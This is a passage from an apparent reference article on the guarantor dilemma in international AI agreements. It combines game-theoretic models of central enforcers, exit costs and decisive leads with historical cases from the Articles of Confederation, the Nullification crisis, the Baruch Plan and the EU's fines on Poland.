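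Fines can keep the members honest, but something must also stop the centre from taking everything. In the model, this is the members' ability to leave. A member stays if what it receives covers its contribution, which requires x to be at least 1/θ. A centre that behaves well keeps 1 − x from each member every year, worth (1 − x)/(1 − δ) in total. If it takes the whole contribution instead, it gets 1 from each member once, and then they all leave. Behaving well is at least as good for the centre if x is no more than δ. A lasting bargain therefore needs

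1/θ ≤ x ≤ δ.

With θ = 1.5 and δ = 0.9, the centre must return between 0.67 and 0.9 of each contribution. Because of the fine, members no longer have to trust one another, but they do have to trust the centre, so the commitment problem has moved to it. They have reason to trust it because it would lose income by robbing them. A centre that kept nothing for itself would have no income to lose. Real officials may also act from duty, which the model leaves out.

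These formulas weaken the case for having a centre at all. A workable x exists only if δθ is at least 1, and in that case the members could have cooperated without a centre in a group of any size. For example, at θ = 1.5 and δ = 0.6, six members can cooperate on their own but seven cannot. A centre would not help the seven, because members would insist on getting back at least 0.67 and the centre would return no more than 0.6. At the same values, two rivals could cooperate comfortably by themselves but could not trust a centre.

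A centre must therefore add something that the members lack. De Figueiredo and Weingast allow that it may produce the common good more efficiently, which would raise θ. It may also detect cheating that members cannot see. Patience could be a third advantage, because in the formulas only the centre's patience limits what it will return. Members contribute because of this year's fine and stay because this year's return covers their costs, so even impatient members could gain from an agency that expected to exist for decades. Firms in a short race might be impatient in this way. The agency would become less patient, however, if it expected one of them soon to be strong enough to ignore it.

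### How a constitution sets the share

Any x in the range can last if everyone expects it to. If the members expect to get back only 0.67, the centre can keep a third of every contribution and leave them no better off than they would be alone. De Figueiredo and Weingast treat a constitution as a vote the members hold before the game begins to choose a cut-off. If the centre ever returns less than that, all the members leave.

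They choose x = δ, the largest share that the centre would still rather return than steal. At δ = 0.9, each member then gains 0.35 a year and the centre keeps 0.1. That is 0.45 of the 0.5 that full use of each contribution would yield. The other 0.05 is lost because the money the centre keeps never goes into the common project. This constitution needs no court above it, which fits Hardin's and Weingast's wider view of constitutions as shared expectations.

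The threat to leave is the weak point, because members would probably prefer to forgive a small theft. Suppose the centre returns 0.85 one year instead of 0.9. Each member loses 0.075 but still gains 0.275 a year by belonging, and the agreed punishment requires all of them to give up that gain for good. A centre that expected forgiveness could take a little more every year. Members of an AI agreement would be similarly tempted to forgive a partner or inspectorate whose breach seemed too small to justify ending the agreement.

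The centre also collects the fines, so it has a reason to fine the innocent. In the model, members deter this by refusing to contribute if the centre ever fines someone who has not been exposed as a shirker. They can do this because a neutral process reveals shirkers to the members and the centre at the same time. If only the centre's inspectors saw the evidence, members could not tell a just fine from theft. An AI agreement whose inspectors reported only to a central body would have the same problem, even if the inspections were excellent.

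### The price of leaving

De Figueiredo and Weingast next suppose that leaving is expensive, mainly because a union may use force against a member that tries to secede. Let c be this exit cost, measured in years of contributions. A member will now put up with losses inside the union as long as they add up to less than c, so the least it will accept falls to

(1 − c(1 − δ))/θ.

The centre's temptation grows at the same time. If it takes everything this year, the members leave next year and pay the exit cost to the centre on their way out, so the theft is worth 1 + δc for each of them. The most that the members can secure falls to

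1 − (1 + δc)(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ(1 − c(1 − δ)). The exit cost therefore shrinks both limits by the same proportion. With θ = 1.5 and δ = 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Exit cost c | Least a member will accept | Most the members can secure | Member's yearly gain at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.45 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

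At an exit cost of 5, a member under the best possible deal loses about a third of its contribution every year. It stays anyway, because those losses add up to 3.25, which is less than the exit cost. At an exit cost of 10, the centre can take everything and nobody leaves. States that foresaw this would refuse to join any union with an exit cost above about 2.6. The danger is greatest when the exit cost rises after states have joined.

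The members' best deal gets worse only if the centre receives the exit cost. De Figueiredo and Weingast treat this cost as something like a ransom that a state facing war pays the centre to let it go. If leaving only destroys value, as in a stalemated civil war, the centre gains nothing by driving members out, and the members can still secure δ. Their worst case does get worse, because they will put up with more before leaving. A central AI body that could seize a departing member's data centres would therefore be more dangerous to its members than one that could only switch them off. The difference is smaller if crippling a member increases the body's relative power.

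Exit costs also differ between members, and the centre can take more from those that find it hardest to leave. At δ = 0.9, a member with an exit cost of 1 can secure 0.81 of its contribution, while one in the same union with an exit cost of 5 can secure only 0.45. De Figueiredo and Weingast suggest, as an illustration, that small states such as Montana and Rhode Island would bear more of the centre's cost than California and New York. In an AI agreement, a country that had no chip industry and relied on the central body for computing power would be in the weak position.

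### How much power members would grant

A more powerful centre is usually more useful but also harder to leave. An army that defends all the states well can also punish a state that secedes. In De Figueiredo and Weingast's model, the members vote on the centre's power. As that power grows, θ rises more and more slowly, while the exit cost rises faster and faster. Each member prefers the level of power at which a small increase would raise θ by the same percentage as it would lower the member's share. The median member decides the vote, so members with high exit costs get a stronger centre than they want.

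Four invented designs show the effect, with δ again at 0.9 and yearly gains given per member.

| Centre | θ | Exit cost | Share returned | Member's gain | Centre's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Moderate | 1.5 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Strong | 1.8 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Very strong | 2.0 | 5 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

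Members would choose the moderate centre over the strong one. The strong centre would produce more in total, but it would take more than the whole increase, leaving members with less. Turning it down makes sense for members even in the long term, because nothing could make the centre share the extra gain with them later.

If the centre designed the union, it would choose the strong version, the most powerful of the four that members would still agree to join. De Figueiredo and Weingast prove this in general. A centre that writes the rules raises its own power until the member with the highest exit cost is only just willing to take part, and it gains at least as much as it would under rules that the members choose. They also conclude that the total benefit falls, but in the invented designs the strong centre raises it from 0.41 to 0.50, while each member's gain drops from 0.22 to 0.13. If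 a leading state or AI project sets up a common body and then invites others into it, the founder could therefore take nearly all of the benefit even if every invitee joins voluntarily.

### Bednar's case for making exit costly

Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, gives almost the opposite advice, that members should usually make leaving as unattractive as they can. In her model, the governments of a union police each other by retaliation. They cannot observe cheating directly, only a noisy signal of how much there is. When the signal passes a threshold, they all reduce their compliance for a time, as states do in a trade war.

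Nobody complies fully in this model, because small amounts of cheating are too hard to notice. In Bednar's worked example, with two states and a central government, each holds back a ninth of what it owes. Her formula implies that doubling the severity of the retaliation would halve this share, but no severity would bring it to zero. A misread signal will sometimes trigger retaliation by mistake, and the members must endure it for the threat to work.

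The option to leave does harm when retaliation begins, because a government that would never leave in good years may prefer to leave then. To keep it in, the others must make retaliation milder, so everyone cheats more in normal years and the union produces less. If independence is somewhat more attractive still, even the mildest retaliation that would discourage cheating drives members out, and the union breaks up although all of them would be better off in a working one. Members gain from being able to leave only if independence is better than the union at its best.

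The two arguments differ mainly in who holds the means of punishment. Bednar's central government is one player among several and suffers from retaliation like the rest. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, a single centre holds everyone's contributions and keeps whatever the members cannot defend. Being hard to leave therefore helps a union whose members punish each other, but is dangerous in a union that has put its resources in one place. An AI agreement would be closer to Bednar's case if any state that left lost access to the others' chips. If a single international project owned the computing power, members would have good reason to keep an easy way out.

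### Why a centre reaches beyond its powers

The centre in these models takes money, but a centre can also take over work that belongs to the members, even when it does that work worse than they do. Bednar, in *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment*, traces this to elections. Voters re-elect a government whose results pass some threshold, rather than rewarding politicians in proportion to their results, and they often cannot tell which level of government was responsible.

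Suppose, for illustration, that voters re-elect a government only if it produces a result of at least 10, and that in its own field its result equals its ability plus or minus up to 2, with every outcome in that range equally likely. A weak government with an ability of 8.5 then has a 12.5% chance of re-election. If it moves into a field that belongs to the states, where it is 5% less effective but results vary by up to 8 either way, its average result falls but its chance of re-election rises to 38%. A strong government with an ability of 11.5 has an 87.5% chance in its own field. It can raise this to 96% by moving into a state field where it is also 5% less effective but results vary by only 1 either way. In Bednar's general result, weak governments move into less predictable state fields, strong ones move into more predictable ones, and those just good enough to satisfy the voters leave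 the states alone.

Madison relied on voters to keep the centre within its limits. Bednar argues that voters can also give the centre a motive to overstep those limits, and she concludes that a union may need judges as well. Her argument also applies to a body without voters if its members judge it by whether its performance reaches a set threshold. For example, the head of an AI inspectorate whose budget depended on visible success might expand into work that national regulators did better, particularly if the inspectorate was failing at its own work.

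Bednar's *The Robust Federation* (2008) extends the point about judges to other safeguards. Courts, elections, party systems and the division of power between branches are each insufficient alone, but together they can make up for each other's weaknesses. The milder safeguards handle ordinary disputes, and governments keep retaliation in reserve for serious breaches. Rival AI powers could retaliate but would have hardly any of the milder safeguards, so they would have to either ignore small violations or punish them as severely as large ones.

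### An enforcer that would rather not punish

In De Figueiredo and Weingast's model, the centre profits from every fine. In practice, enforcement usually costs the enforcer something, and a state asked to impose sanctions or risk a war may prefer to do nothing. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) models enforcers who bear such a cost. Ordinary members of a group, called producers, decide how much to cooperate. A few specialised enforcers benefit from that cooperation and can harm a producer at a cost to themselves.

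In the best arrangement, enforcers punish a cheat once, as hard as they are willing to, and everyone then returns to normal. If an enforcer fails to punish, all the producers stop cooperating, and fear of this collapse keeps the enforcers punishing. The producers should shun the cheat as well only when the enforcers' weapons are too weak to deter cheating alone. Shunning reduces future cooperation, which is the enforcers' only reward for punishing, so they would punish less.

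Specialised enforcers also make accidents less dangerous. When the whole community enforces a rule by withdrawing cooperation, one mistake can spread. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention accounts of small offences in Somalia that grew into major feuds. With enforcers, cooperation collapses only if a producer makes a mistake and an enforcer then fails to respond properly. This supports having some kind of common enforcer among AI powers, because they would often misjudge one another's secret work.

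The arrangement works only while the enforcer needs the producers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky recognise that enforcers may use their weapons to rob the people they protect, and they regard this as similar to the problem of making enforcers punish correctly. The two problems are no longer similar if the enforcer can do without everyone else's cooperation. An AI project that could run its own factories and laboratories would have little to fear from a general strike.

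### A prize that ends the game

Everything so far assumes that a cheat can be punished later, which fails if a power gains an irreversible lead. The following calculation is this reference's own and extends the model without a centre. With two powers, θ = 1.5 and δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 0.5 a year, or 5 in total, and cheating once is worth only 0.75, so cooperation is very secure.

Now suppose that cheating also brings a chance p of a decisive lead worth W. Cheating is then worth 0.75 + pW. If W is 50, ten times the value of cooperating, cooperation fails when p is above 8.5%. That threshold rises to 42.5% if W is 10 and falls to less than 1% if W is 500.

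Patience helps much less here than in the ordinary model, where two powers that care enough about the future can always cooperate. A permanent lead also pays off in the future, so patient rivals value it more. If the winner receives 5 a year forever, starting the year after it cheats, then at δ = 0.9 cooperation fails when the chance of winning exceeds 9.4%. That limit never rises above 10%, however patient the two powers are. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) similarly argues that war can be rational for both sides, even without any misunderstanding, if an advantage won today makes it easier to win tomorrow.

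Fines are also less useful, because nobody can collect them from the winner, so they deter only through the chance that the attempt fails. With the prize at 50, a 25% chance of success would require a penalty for failure of 11, a 50% chance would require 41.5, and a 90% chance would require more than 400. That last penalty is about 80 times the value of the agreement, and it is hard to see how a guarantor could take that much from a cheat. Early detection lowers p, the chance of success. If inspectors could find a secret project soon enough to cut p from 20% to 5%, cooperation would hold again without any fine.

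The prize also gives a centre a reason to cheat. If the same two powers set up a centre under the constitutional rule, it would return 0.9 of each contribution and keep 0.1. That income would be worth exactly as much as a single theft, so any chance of also winning the prize would make the centre cheat. If that chance were 5%, the members would have to let the centre keep 0.225 of each contribution to keep it honest, which would cut their yearly gain from 0.35 to 0.16. Above a chance of about 9%, no share that the members would accept is large enough.

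The numbers are arbitrary, and nobody knows the true value of p or W for AI. The calculation also leaves out the loser's suffering and each side's fear of the other. Fear would make cooperation less attractive, since cooperating is worth less than 5 to a power that expects its rival to cheat. But a large penalty for trying and failing, such as a war, would raise the limit on p. The result holds even if nobody thinks a decisive lead is likely, provided the prize is large enough.

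### How strong a safe enforcer could be

De Figueiredo and Weingast let the centre impose a fine but do not consider how much force it needs to collect the money. This second calculation, also this reference's own, treats strength as a single quantity that can be added across members, as Madison did when he compared a federal army with the state militias. Madison worked out only how weak the centre must be to lose to the states, but a guarantor must also be strong enough to do its job.

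Let S be the combined strength of the members, s the strength of the strongest one and E the strength of the enforcer. The enforcer acts alone against a violator, so it needs more strength than any single member, which means E > s. It might also collude with a member to dominate the others. The most dangerous partner is the strongest, and the rest can resist the pair only if E + s is less than S − s. A safe enforcer must therefore satisfy

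s < E < S − 2s.

There is room between these limits only if s is less than a third of S. With the members' strengths expressed as percentages of their total, some examples are:

| Members' strengths | E must exceed | E must stay below | Safe enforcer possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 50 | 0 | No |
| 33, 33, 33 | 33 | 33 | No |
| 40, 30, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 20 | No |
| 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 30 | 40 | Yes |
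| Ten members with 10 each | 10 | 80 | Yes |

In the fourth case, an enforcer with a strength of 35 could defeat any single member, but if it joined the strongest, their combined strength of 65 would be less than the other members' 70. Two powers can never have a safe enforcer, because one of them always holds at least half of their total strength. A safe enforcer requires at least four members, or six if it might collude with two of them at once.

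The enforcer can be weaker if other members help it against a violator. When all of them help, a safe enforcer is possible as long as no member holds half of the total strength, and the enforcer may need no force of its own, only the ability to organise the others. If only half of their strength joins in, the strongest member can hold at most about 43% of the total. Help against an enforcer that turns on its members matters just as much. If the enforcer acts alone against violators and only half of the remaining strength would resist a takeover, no member can hold more than a fifth of the total.

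Adding an enforcer does not solve the problem of two powers. If the enforcer and the weaker power can together restrain the stronger, they can also dominate it whenever they choose. Making defence easier than attack does not solve the problem either. If defenders fought twice as effectively as attackers, the limit on the strongest member would rise from a third to 40%, but no defensive advantage would raise it above half.

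The members' strengths may not add up. Hobbes thought that large crowds get in their own way, and if coalitions waste part of their strength, the enforcer has to be weaker still to be safe. One AI system might also defeat any number of inferior ones, so the number of members would not matter. A national government fails the test because it is stronger than all its AI companies together, but voters, courts and officials restrain it, and the companies have to rely on them.

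The calculation also assumes that the enforcer punishes by winning a fight. A body that controlled something every member needed, such as spare parts for chip factories, could hurt a violator without being able to conquer anyone. It could then be strong enough to enforce the bargain without being strong enough to rule the members, so a safe enforcer might be possible even for two powers.

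## Historical cases of weak or contested enforcers

The United States has had both a weak central government and a contested one. In the 1780s Congress could not make the states pay what they owed, and in 1832 South Carolina defied a federal government that had warships in its harbour. In 1946 American officials proposed an international atomic authority, but it was never created, partly because the Soviet Union thought it would be a tool of the United States. The European Union has no army, but it collects fines from member governments that refuse to pay them.

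### The United States before the Constitution

The thirteen American states finished ratifying the Articles of Confederation in 1781, while still at war with Britain. They agreed to share the costs of the army and other common business. Congress decided how much money it needed and sent each state a request for its share, called a requisition. The state legislatures were supposed to raise the money through their own taxes.

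Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could not make the states pay what they owed. It had no taxes of its own, no court that could collect from a state and, after the war, only a few hundred soldiers. In 1781 Madison and two colleagues drafted an amendment that would have let Congress use the army and navy against states in arrears, but Congress did not adopt it. Congress also asked for the right to collect a 5% duty on imports. Any change to the Articles needed the consent of all thirteen states, and the request failed in December 1782, according to *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC). Congress made a second request in 1783. In 1786, according to the Tax Foundation, it considered charging late states 10% a year and collecting the taxes itself, but it never obtained either power under the Articles.

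In 1785 Congress requisitioned $3 million from the states, four times as much as the year before. The legislatures of New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the request, according to an American history textbook from Macmillan. Over the 1780s the states paid less than half of what Congress requested. Everyone could see which states were behind on their payments, so in the terms of de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, a state that didn't pay was nearly certain to be exposed but faced no fine.

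Poverty only partly explains why the American states failed to fund a national army. During Shays' Rebellion, in 1786 and 1787, indebted farmers in western Massachusetts closed the courts and marched on a federal arsenal. *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (Cain and Dougherty, 1999) concludes that the states had enough resources to fund a national army, but each had an incentive to hold back its contribution. Massachusetts eventually put the rebellion down with a militia that Boston merchants paid for.

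Madison analysed the failure in *Vices of the Political System of the United States* (1787), which he wrote a month before the Constitutional Convention. He thought the drafters of the Articles had trusted too much in the good faith of state legislatures. Any common measure falls more heavily on some states than others, and each state exaggerates its own burden. A state that would gladly pay may also hold back because it doubts that the others will. Edmund Randolph, the governor of Virginia, similarly complained that every state excused its own failure to pay by pointing to the likely default of the others, in a remark quoted in Dougherty's *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (2009).

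Madison also saw a legal danger in a union that was only a treaty between sovereign powers, because a breach by one state would release all the others and give them a right to dissolve the union. He wanted a government neutral enough to stop one part of society from invading the rights of another, yet controlled enough not to pursue interests of its own. This is the guarantor dilemma, and he hoped a large republic with many competing interests would ease it.

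The new Constitution mostly avoided the need to coerce states. Madison told the Convention that using force against a state would look more like a declaration of war than a punishment. Congress instead gained the power to tax people and imports directly, and federal courts could enforce its laws against individuals. A merchant who did not pay the import duty could lose his cargo without a confrontation between his state and the federal government. Specially elected conventions ratified the Constitution in each state, which made it harder to treat as a treaty between legislatures.

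*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation*, an article in *Economic Affairs*, argues that Congress's difficulty in raising money under the Articles was a benefit. That makes sense if the main danger is a central government that takes too much. An international AI body might be safer for its members if it had to ask them for every dollar, inspector and data centre. But the American experience suggests that governments often would not provide them, even if they agreed with the body's aims. A body that could license and inspect AI companies directly would depend less on each government's goodwill, although a government could still keep the inspectors out.

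The American states spent six years under the Articles of Confederation learning that their central government was too weak, and they were still able to replace it. If one AI power gained an irreversible lead in that time, it would have little reason to help create a central enforcer.

### South Carolina defies the tariff

By 1832 the federal government had customs officers, courts and a navy, and nobody disputed that the Constitution let Congress tax imports. In 1828 and 1832 Congress set high tariffs to protect manufacturers, most of them in the North. South Carolina's planters, who sold their cotton abroad and paid more for goods because of the tariffs, held that a tax meant to protect industry rather than raise revenue was unconstitutional.

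John Calhoun, then vice-president, had anonymously supplied the theory in 1828, arguing that a state could nullify a federal law, making it void within its borders unless three-quarters of the states amended the Constitution to allow it. This would have given every state a veto over enforcement against itself. In November 1832 a South Carolina convention declared both tariffs void from the following February. It barred appeals to the Supreme Court on the matter and threatened to leave the Union if the federal government used force.

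The federal government was much stronger than South Carolina, which had less than a twentieth of the country's population, and more than half of the state's people were enslaved. President Andrew Jackson sent ships and reinforced the forts in Charleston harbour, and he declared in December that no state had the right to leave. The state's governor called for volunteers, and many thousands signed up. Congress passed the Force Act, which let Jackson use the army and navy to collect the duties. It also let him move the customs house to a fort or a ship and hold each cargo until its owner paid in cash. Officials could then collect the duties there, and South Carolina would have had to attack them to stop it.

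No other state joined South Carolina. Several Southern legislatures disliked the tariff but condemned nullification. In *Federalist 46* Madison had expected neighbouring states to unite against federal overreach, but these states stayed out because they did not agree that this was overreach. Calhoun and Senator Henry Clay then arranged a compromise that would cut the duties in stages to 20% by 1842. Jackson signed the lower tariff and the Force Act on the same day, 2 March 1833. Within two weeks South Carolina's convention withdrew its ordinance. It then nullified the Force Act, which was no longer needed.

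Each side could claim to have won. Historians cannot test whether the threat or the concession would have been enough alone, but both probably mattered. Force alone might have started a war and drawn in sympathetic states, while a concession alone would have shown every state that defiance works. The settlement also did not resolve who decides whether a state may leave the Union. South Carolina seceded in December 1860, ten other states followed, and the federal government needed a four-year war to bring them back.

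The customs ship is probably the most useful detail for AI. An enforcer that can collect what it is owed by such narrow means doesn't have to occupy the member's territory, and the other side has to decide whether to shoot first. Limits on chip exports are similar because they take effect at the border. But an unpaid tariff did no permanent harm, so Jackson could wait from November to March while Congress bargained. If a government waited four months while a rival finished training a dangerous AI system, there might be nothing left to bargain over. The leading AI powers are also far larger relative to any coalition against them than South Carolina was relative to the rest of the Union.

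### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The wartime allies agreed to create a body to discuss controlling atomic energy, but they never agreed on a system for doing it. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers decided that the United Nations should set up an Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet Union insisted that the Commission report on security matters to the Security Council, where each of the five great powers had a veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that most members of the General Assembly, which decided by majority vote, were closer to the Americans.

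A State Department committee, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, drew up the first detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every mine, plant and laboratory that could contribute to a bomb. The planners doubted that inspectors could keep up with national programmes, but if only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, anyone else caught doing it would plainly be cheating. They also wanted to spread the plants across countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. They deliberately left out punishment to avoid signalling distrust of the Soviet Union.

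Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made punishment central to it. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the Commission, he estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He argued that debate would take too long, so violators must have no veto. He also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, because it could not otherwise recognise misuse. A guarantor for AI might need a similar lead to recognise misuse, but its members would fear that lead.

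The Authority would have had no army. States would have had to carry out the punishments, and in 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) includes atomic attack among the penalties the plan allowed. It also sides with critics of the time, including Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, who thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council's rules, and only the threat of war would have deterred a violation.

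The veto mattered more to the Soviet Union as protection from everyday control. In March 1947 its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, told the Security Council that his country could not count on the goodwill of the majority in the Authority's governing body. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947) reports his argument that the Soviet Union could not let such a majority decide the fate of its economy, nor give inspectors unlimited access to its plants. His fear was reasonable, and an American official would have objected just as strongly to a communist majority. The body would have owned Soviet uranium and managed Soviet reactors, and the United States could usually have secured a majority of the votes.

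The two governments also disagreed about who should disarm first. Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. The process would move in stages, and an early one was a survey of uranium deposits, which would have revealed Soviet secrets before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have taken the information and then abandoned the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same point in 1946, writing that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to show both at once.

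Gromyko's counterproposal reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. According to *Atomic Energy*, a July 1946 press report on Papers Past, he insisted that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any against itself. Under either proposal, one side would have had to give up its main advantage and then rely on the other's promise, a commitment problem with no guarantor to solve it.

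The Soviet position shifted a little. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway (Wilson Center), describes how Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, provided that it came under the Security Council. In 1948 Soviet diplomats proposed that the ban and the control system take effect at the same time. Both proposals kept the veto. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) cabled home on 30 December that the Commission had approved Baruch's approach by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, when the United States already had more than a hundred.

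A fairer enforcer might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Truman's officials saw the bomb as their answer to the much larger Soviet army in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes was enough to sink the talks. They stress that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a mortal threat, a problem better diplomacy could not have removed. Moreover, with two dominant powers, no enforcer can be both safe and strong enough to win by force. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence about international control in general, but stronger evidence about control that the leading power designs and two hostile states must both accept.

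### Doubts about using nuclear history for AI

Many scholars doubt that nuclear history is a useful guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the analogy and collects the objections to it. Critics argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general technology that businesses use everywhere. They add that software is easy to copy and hard to detect, that private firms lead AI development, that the technology changes quickly, and that governments disagree about how dangerous it is. By contrast, photographs of Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons clear in 1945.

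Zaidi and Dafoe raise similar objections to their own comparison. They add that the early nuclear period is in effect a single case, in which one accident might have changed the outcome. They therefore recommend studying how officials reasoned at the time more than how events turned out. They also note that relations between the great powers were in some ways worse then than in 2021, when they wrote.

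Nuclear weapons and AI differ in a way that directly affects enforcement. A country that can still retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, so the advantage levels off. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no such plateau for AI. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If AI never produces a similar stalemate, rivals may never reach the point at which nuclear agreements started to work, and the nuclear comparison would be too optimistic.

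In other respects AI may be easier to control. Advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and several works in Hatz's review treat them as a rough counterpart to uranium. In one of them, Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could be about as hard as verifying a nuclear one if governments prepare the methods in advance. But chips do not give off radiation, and someone who steals a trained model can use it without building the data center that trained it.

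Hatz argues that the comparison does not require the two technologies to be alike. Researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from designs that failed, and to make bold proposals respectable, since serious governments once discussed something as radical as world ownership of uranium. Learning from failed designs is the most convincing of these uses for the guarantor dilemma. The quarrel over who should give up an advantage first did not depend on the physics of uranium, and it would come up again if a leading AI state asked its rivals to open their data centres before it had restrained itself. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum post from June 2026 on the plan and superintelligence, describes the American offer as a "pinky promise". Claims about how long cheating takes or how easily inspectors can find it do depend on the technology, so researchers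 should not carry them over from uranium to software.

### Daily fines on Poland

Members of the EU agree that its law binds them and that its Court of Justice decides what the law means. The Court can order a government to pay a daily fine until it complies. The EU has no police or soldiers to collect the money, but its executive, the European Commission, manages the common budget, from which Poland receives large sums for farming and regional development.

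In the late 2010s Poland's Law and Justice (PiS) government created a disciplinary chamber in the Supreme Court that could punish judges for the content of their rulings. The European Commission sued over later changes to the system. In July 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the disputed rules until the case was decided. Poland did not, and in October the Court imposed a penalty of €1 million a day, which began on 3 November 2021.

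Poland never sent the money, so the Commission subtracted it from payments that the EU owed Poland, a procedure called offsetting. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* (2025) gives the dates, which imply a total of more than €550 million before interest. Poland's Constitutional Court declared the penalty unconstitutional, but this had no practical effect because the Commission could collect the money without any Polish official acting. In 1916 West Virginia's legislators could delay paying Virginia by going home, whereas Polish legislators could not delay payment that way.

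Poland changed its law in June 2022. In April 2023 the Court found that the change carried out most of its interim order and halved the fine to €500,000 a day. The fine ran until June 2023, when the final judgment went against Poland. Poland argued that it should have paid the lower rate from July 2022. In February 2025 the EU's General Court, which hears such cases first, rejected this argument and upheld deductions of about €320 million. It held that the reduction applied only to the future and that the Commission had no right to lower a fine on its own because a member had partly complied.

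The fines probably influenced Poland less than the larger sum that Brussels withheld. Courthouse News attributes Poland's concession in 2022 to the EU's refusal to release billions in Covid-19 recovery money. Poland still complied only in part, and the dispute ended only after voters replaced the PiS government in 2023, according to European Newsroom. The new government cooperated with the Commission but still wanted the fines returned. Notes from Poland's *EU court upholds €320m rule-of-law fine issued against Poland under former government* (2025) reports that the new government blamed its predecessors after the 2025 ruling and announced an appeal.

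A second dispute shows the same limits. In 2021 the Court ordered Poland to stop mining coal at Turów, near the Czech border, while it heard a Czech complaint. Poland kept mining, and from September the Court fined it €500,000 a day. The two governments settled in February 2022 with the mine still open, and the Commission kept the €68.5 million it had deducted for the fines. Agence Europe's *Turów mine* reports that Poland's last appeal failed in January 2026.

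The EU had a stronger sanction, suspending Poland's voting rights, but could not use it in practice. Every other government first had to agree that Poland had seriously breached the union's values, and Hungary promised to block this. Baruch had wanted to prevent this kind of obstruction by removing the veto over punishments. Offsetting required only the Court's order, not the consent of other governments.

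An AI body could copy this arrangement if it held deposits from its members or distributed something they needed, such as computing power. It could then punish a breach without needing anything from the violator. The Polish case also suggests that such a penalty works slowly, since almost a year passed between the first order and the new law. A government racing for a decisive lead might treat the lost money as a cost of winning. Poland was also unusually exposed, because it received so much from the EU budget and large majorities of Poles wanted to stay in the EU. The leading AI states would more likely pay into a common fund than depend on it.

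### Who held the money, the weapons and the right to leave

| Case | Money | Weapons | Right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles of Confederation, 1781–1789 | The states; Congress could only ask | Mostly state militias | The Articles called the union perpetual, but nobody could hold a state in it |
| Nullification, 1832–1833 | The federal government, through customs | The federal government, with state volunteers against it | South Carolina claimed it and Jackson denied it |
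| Baruch Plan, 1946 | National governments; the Authority would have held the uranium | The United States alone had atomic bombs; the Soviet Union had the larger army in Europe | Baruch's speech gave no procedure, and seizing a plant would have been a crime |
| EU and Poland, 2021–2023 | The Commission held funds owed to Poland | National governments | Any member may leave, as Britain did in 2020 |

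The central authority got its money in the two cases where it handled payments to or from the member. The EU did so without weapons, and Jackson needed his mostly to protect the officials who collected the duties. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress would have been unable to pay a larger army even if it had had one.

The right to leave affected how much a member could safely concede. Poles could accept a court in Luxembourg with power over their budget payments partly because Poland could leave the EU without fear of invasion. Leaving would have been expensive, but most of the cost would have been lost trade rather than a gain for the Commission, which is the less dangerous kind of exit cost in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model. The Soviet Union could not have left Baruch's scheme as safely. Once the Authority ran Soviet reactors, taking them back would have been a crime under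 the treaty, at a time when the main accuser, the United States, had the only bombs.

The United States and China are closer to the position of 1946 than to Poland's. Each has its own money and weapons, and no common body owes them anything it could withhold. They would have to give such a body something valuable before it could punish them, and each would want the other to contribute first.

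## Statistical studies of outside guarantors and treaty enforcement

Political scientists have compared large numbers of peace settlements, treaties and alliances, some with an outside enforcer and some without. They compare many because a single case has too many peculiarities to show how often a guarantor changes the outcome.

### Civil wars with and without a guarantor

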